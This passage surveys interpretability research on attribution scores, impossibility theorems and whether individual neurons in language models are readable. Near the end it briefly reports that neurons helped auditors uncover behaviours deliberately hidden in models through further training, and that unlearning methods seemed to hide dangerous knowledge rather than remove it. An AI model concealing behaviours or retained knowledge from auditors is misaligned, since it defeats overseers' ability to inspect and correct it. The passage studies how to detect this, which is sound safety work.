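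SHAP, a widely used method, divides the credit differently, using Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution when the parts are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Whichever part comes first raises y by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores ½. But each part also scores ½ if y = (a + b)/2, even though removing one part then lowers the output from 1 to ½ instead of leaving it at 1.

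A better formula for the scores can't fix this in general, because any method that gives each part one number produces too few numbers. Twenty parts, each present or absent, can form 1,048,576 combinations, but they get only 20 scores. Those scores can describe all the combinations if the parts' effects add up, but not if the parts can interact freely.

Real networks can have similar back-ups. Ameisen and colleagues point out that parts which were inactive at first may compensate for a change, and they often see several mechanisms contributing to an answer in parallel. RelP's tests can't detect these errors because they measure agreement with activation patching of one part at a time. If either of two parts was sufficient by itself, activation patching would give both a score of zero, and a correlation of 1 would mean that RelP had reproduced those zeros.

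### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline, such as a black image or the average over the training data. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input receives the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

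The theorem is about using these scores to predict what happens when one input changes a little. It makes two main assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

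Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of reporting that it is absent when it is, both for the least favourable model. Flipping a coin without using the scores gives ½ for each, so using the scores is not guaranteed to beat guessing.

Two models can give an input the same attribution score under completeness but respond in opposite directions to a small change in that input. Suppose each model has one input, x, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A outputs x everywhere. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, and from there it outputs 2 − x. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases A's output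 and decreases B's. The scores match because completeness uses only the outputs at x = 0 and x = 1, regardless of how the output changes between them.

The theorem is consistent with the success of integrated gradients on min(x, 1). The score of 1 correctly measures how much the output changes between x = 0 and x = 2. The plain gradient at x = 2 is zero, which is also correct, because moving x slightly away from 2 doesn't change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for this second kind of question when the change is small enough.

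A worst-case theorem may not matter in practice if the difficult models never occur, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The networks were small, and the experiments scored inputs rather than internal parts of a language model.

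*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different limit, which concerns retraining. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either one, so a ranking that correctly describes each model must change from one training run to the next. Averaging over many runs gives a stable result, but it ties the two inputs instead of ranking them. This limit applies to rankings meant to describe a training procedure, and a ranking can still be accurate for one particular trained model.

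### Testing a precise question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues reply to their own theorem by recommending that users state exactly what they want to know and test it on the model. To find out whether the output depends on an input, for example, one can try random nearby values and look for any change. If the output never changes, the test never reports a dependence. If it changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, the chance of detecting this with n trials is

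1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect the dependence about 92 per cent of the time. The test can therefore beat guessing where SHAP and integrated gradients offer no such guarantee, because it uses the model's outputs near the point of interest instead of a score that depends on a distant baseline.

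The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time takes about 20,000 trials. Researchers can't test every combination of parts in a language model, but they can easily test a particular pair. For max(a, b), removing both parts in one additional run reveals the dependence that removing them separately misses. Researchers still need a reason to try that pair, and an attribution graph can give them one if it shows two separate paths to the same answer.

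## Single neurons, once judged unreadable

Attribution graphs usually describe a network in terms of dictionary latents, because for years most of the field believed that the network's individual neurons could not be interpreted. If a network uses the same neurons for unrelated features, this limit is structural, and a better description of a single neuron would not remove it. Several studies from 2026 dispute that premise. In their tests, most neurons in modern models have one main role, at least when they fire strongly.

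### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known evidence comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others also described a circuit in which a signal for cars seemed to spread over a group of dog neurons, and they took this as an example of superposition.

Neurons in language models looked even less promising. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their small model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write descriptions of GPT-2's neurons, and only about 1.7 per cent were interpretable even by their most generous measure.

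*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Yet both neurons respond to both features, because neither direction lines up with a neuron. A change of coordinates would separate these features completely, but no change of coordinates can do that when there are more features than dimensions.

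### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the evidence from image models. Cammarata blames faults in InceptionV1's architecture and weak tools that made its late layers look worse than they were. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, the cat-and-car neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces and rising flames also activate it, while round shapes suppress it. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports that the dog neurons have also been reinterpreted, as detectors of symmetrical objects facing the camera, and that their signal goes on to the circuits for both cars and dogs.

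New descriptions like these are weak evidence, since a determined observer can find something in common among almost any set of pictures. Retraining experiments provide stronger evidence. InceptionV1 has almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer, but with a more modern architecture and the same training data and model size, 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, the small versions should have had the most neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

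Cammarata also cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The remaining neurons were still readable, and one responded to curves at many angles, which separate neurons had previously detected. Curves may have been an easy case, because they appear in nearly every photograph, and in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, superposition is worthwhile only for rare features.

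An older architecture change gives another reason for caution. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses an activation function that made more neurons readable, but its designers suspected that it also created two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons would dominate whenever they were present, and the rest would have a large effect only when no aligned features were active. Anyone who looked only at strongly firing neurons would miss the second tier.

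The image model AlexNet also provides contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that AlexNet's neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than the principal components of its activations did. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata's account would also predict messy neurons there.

### What one job means for a gated neuron

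Most current language models have gated neurons. Each computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and its activation is SiLU(g) × u. SiLU stays near zero when g is negative and approaches g when g is large. If g and u are both 3, the activation is about 8.6. If u is −3 instead, it is about −8.6, and if g is −3 and u is 3, it is only about −0.4. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream, so it can push the stream in two opposite directions. Cammarata counts these two poles separately.

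In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one neuron branching out into related territory, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might well count two jobs. Neurons also respond to more loosely related text when they fire weakly. For example, a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines.

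### How many firings the model needs

Weak firings matter less if the model hardly uses them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. In each layer, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This is good evidence that the model relies mainly on strong firings for ordinary text, although an average could hide larger damage on unusual inputs.

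The result looks different across model sizes. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each token. These are the results for the dense models, which have no router:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
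| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons required fell with model size in every family, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3, but the count rose because larger models have so many more neurons. Whether neurons become easier to work with at scale therefore depends on the purpose. The share is the relevant measure of whether a typical neuron is selective, but someone who wants to explain everything a model does on one token has about 20 times as many neurons to read in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. The largest model requires about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, whereas Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries aim for 10 to 150 active latents. This comparison is rough because the two figures don't come with equal damage to the model's predictions.

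Goodfire's own result is also less impressive when the whole layer is counted. Tigges and colleagues left one group of neurons untouched because it processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons if that group is included, rather than 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce the share to 12 per cent.

The router can also make neurons look more selective. If it sends a group of neurons only tokens about law, those neurons will appear to specialise in law. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The model that Tigges and colleagues used routes tokens less by content, so the effect may be smaller there.

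### Descriptions that predict when a neuron fires

Tigges and colleagues studied what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output. They then sorted its firings into groups, or modes, based on these connections. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The study also includes random directions as baselines, which are necessary because clustering can find apparent groups in almost anything.

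AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways. A judge given only a neuron's description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When a neuron was removed, activations simulated from its description repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a repair could fix. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

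The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text. If a neuron fires only on passages about Colorado's mountains, the description "Colorado" is too broad, but it will still distinguish such a passage from a random one about tax law. Cammarata ran a harder test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, using new examples that should activate a neuron and similar ones that shouldn't. DeepTech深科技 reports that, where the explanations were testable, 76 per cent of the first kind produced strong activations, as did 11 per cent of the second. The descriptions are clearly informative, but far from exact.

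They also depend on the text researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how well the explanations would work on jailbreaks, nonsense, and patterns a model must learn from the prompt itself. Failures on such text would matter for safety work, which often concerns behaviour that ordinary documents don't elicit. Researchers can easily add such text to the tests, though they can't include every situation in advance.

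### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

Neurons seemed to make poor circuits partly because researchers measured them in the wrong place. An MLP computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce the layer's output. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used entries of that output, each of which mixes all the neurons' activations. When Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP removed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents.

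Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". For each type of sentence, they used 300 pairs of examples to select a circuit of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested it on 40 new pairs with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average activation over the dataset. Suppose the intact model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one, and this gap is 1 point with every neuron at its average. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 4.8, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect faithfulness. Setting only those 200 to their averages also removed almost all of the gap.

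This is compatible with models needing many thousands of neurons per token. Neurons held at their average still supply whatever the test sentences share, so the circuit only has to account for the difference between singular and plural. Arora and colleagues also returned to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found small sets of neurons for the step from city to state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

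### The Jacobian lens

A neuron's output vector is a list of thousands of numbers, which need translating before anyone can read them. An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the matrix that turns final activations into scores for tokens. This works only if the middle layer represents things in the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced, first estimates what the intervening layers do:

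token scores = W J h

Here h is the activation or direction to decode, and W is the final matrix. J is how the final activation changes in response to a small change in the activation at h's layer, averaged over many prompts and positions. If a small change in the direction of h usually moves the final activation towards "Paris", the lens gives "Paris" a high score, even if the logit lens decodes h as something else.

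The rows of W J also provide a direction for each token, which researchers can add to or subtract from an activation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these directions can steer a model towards or away from a concept, while older lenses are of little use for steering. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) built steering vectors from a few tokens and tested them on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. The vectors worked very well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but were brittle and prone to causing hallucinations for complex behaviours that can't be described in a few words.

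The average can hide effects. If a direction raises the score for "Paris" by 1 in half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the lens gives 0, even though the direction changes the score in every prompt. The underlying problem, according to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), is that a Jacobian is accurate only for small changes around one activation, while the lens applies one average everywhere.

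Better fitting reduces some of this error. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that a few positions account for most of the effect and that the others act as noise. Using only the strongest 10 to 20 per cent of positions made the lens significantly better. Anthropic's extended version, the J++ lens, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster of activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Neither change helps with concepts that have no single-token name, and the original lens is also uninformative outside a certain range of layers.

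### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These contexts have little else in common, so the neuron looks incoherent if judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

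In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, so a reader doesn't need a new vocabulary for each layer.

These results are evidence against one version of superposition, in which a neuron's output mixes unrelated directions and other neurons cancel the unwanted ones, but they don't establish that each neuron fires for one reason. Predicting when the "John" neuron will fire still requires a list of unrelated contexts. The test also depends on the lens, which could miss a second concept that no single token names.

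A readable neuron may still hold only a small part of a fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so researchers can interpret them. But to read or edit the fact, researchers have to find the whole group.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives another reason not to assign a direction one fixed meaning. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. Hewitt trained it to do this, so ordinary neurons may not behave the same way. But a neuron also adds one vector at varying strengths, and a description of its effect at high strength may be wrong at lower strengths.

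### Neurons as detectors and steering directions

A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions and readings with the Jacobian lens. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. As detectors, neurons therefore have much the same weakness as SAE latents. Both are most attractive when an auditor has no labels or doesn't yet know what to look for.

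Neurons did about as well as trained methods when used as steering directions. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training. In another case study, they helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Because neurons are part of the model, these comparisons need no new dictionary each time someone retrains the model.

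### What transcoders find beyond neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that when a transcoder is trained to replace an MLP, many of its latents are nearly copies of single neurons, with matching input and output directions. If neurons were hopelessly mixed, the transcoder should have found something quite different. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these latents made up 6 per cent of the dictionary in the smallest model tested and 37 per cent in the largest, and accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all latent activity. They were rare in early layers.

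The copies of neurons were also far more reproducible than the other latents. In a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, 94 per cent of the copies had a close match in a transcoder trained from another seed, compared with about 9 per cent of the other latents. With a million latents, the figures were 91 and 1 per cent. Neurons therefore seem to keep part of the dictionary stable across runs, while much of the rest varies. But about half of the matching latents in the million-latent transcoder were not copies of neurons, so not all the reproducible structure lies in single neurons.

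Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only a layer's strongest neurons and trained a linear correction for their combined output. This method damaged the model's predictions less than a transcoder did, even though it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Evidently, some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct has little effect on those predictions.

Dictionaries kept an advantage with narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the neuron and the latent that best detected it. The neurons had a high mean AUC of 0.988, but in the passage that activated each unit most strongly, the neuron almost never fired on the right phrase, while the latent did so 75.6 per cent of the time. The figure for neurons in one mixture-of-experts model was 20.1 per cent, perhaps because that model has many more neurons.

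Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents at their highest activations, but clearly harder to interpret across the full range. 高 attributes nearly the opposite finding to Cammarata, that SAE latents respond several times more broadly than neurons. The models, tools and measures of breadth may all have differed, so the two findings don't show which unit is narrower in general.

### Where superposition may remain

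Even if neurons are mostly readable, superposition could exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream has to carry information from every layer in far fewer dimensions, so it needs compression more. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would add too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than superposition saved. A method that splits a model's weights into components also found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. This suggests that the neurons are not in superposition, but the method may have missed some components.

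In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from superposition, in which neurons contribute to several features depending on context. They add that even perfectly chosen features would have misleading connections between them. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has more than 450,000 neurons that all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so interference connects many of them. Some of these connections may join neurons that never fire on the same text, and others may slightly harm the model's predictions. Even if researchers named every neuron correctly, they would still have to test on actual inputs which connections the model uses.
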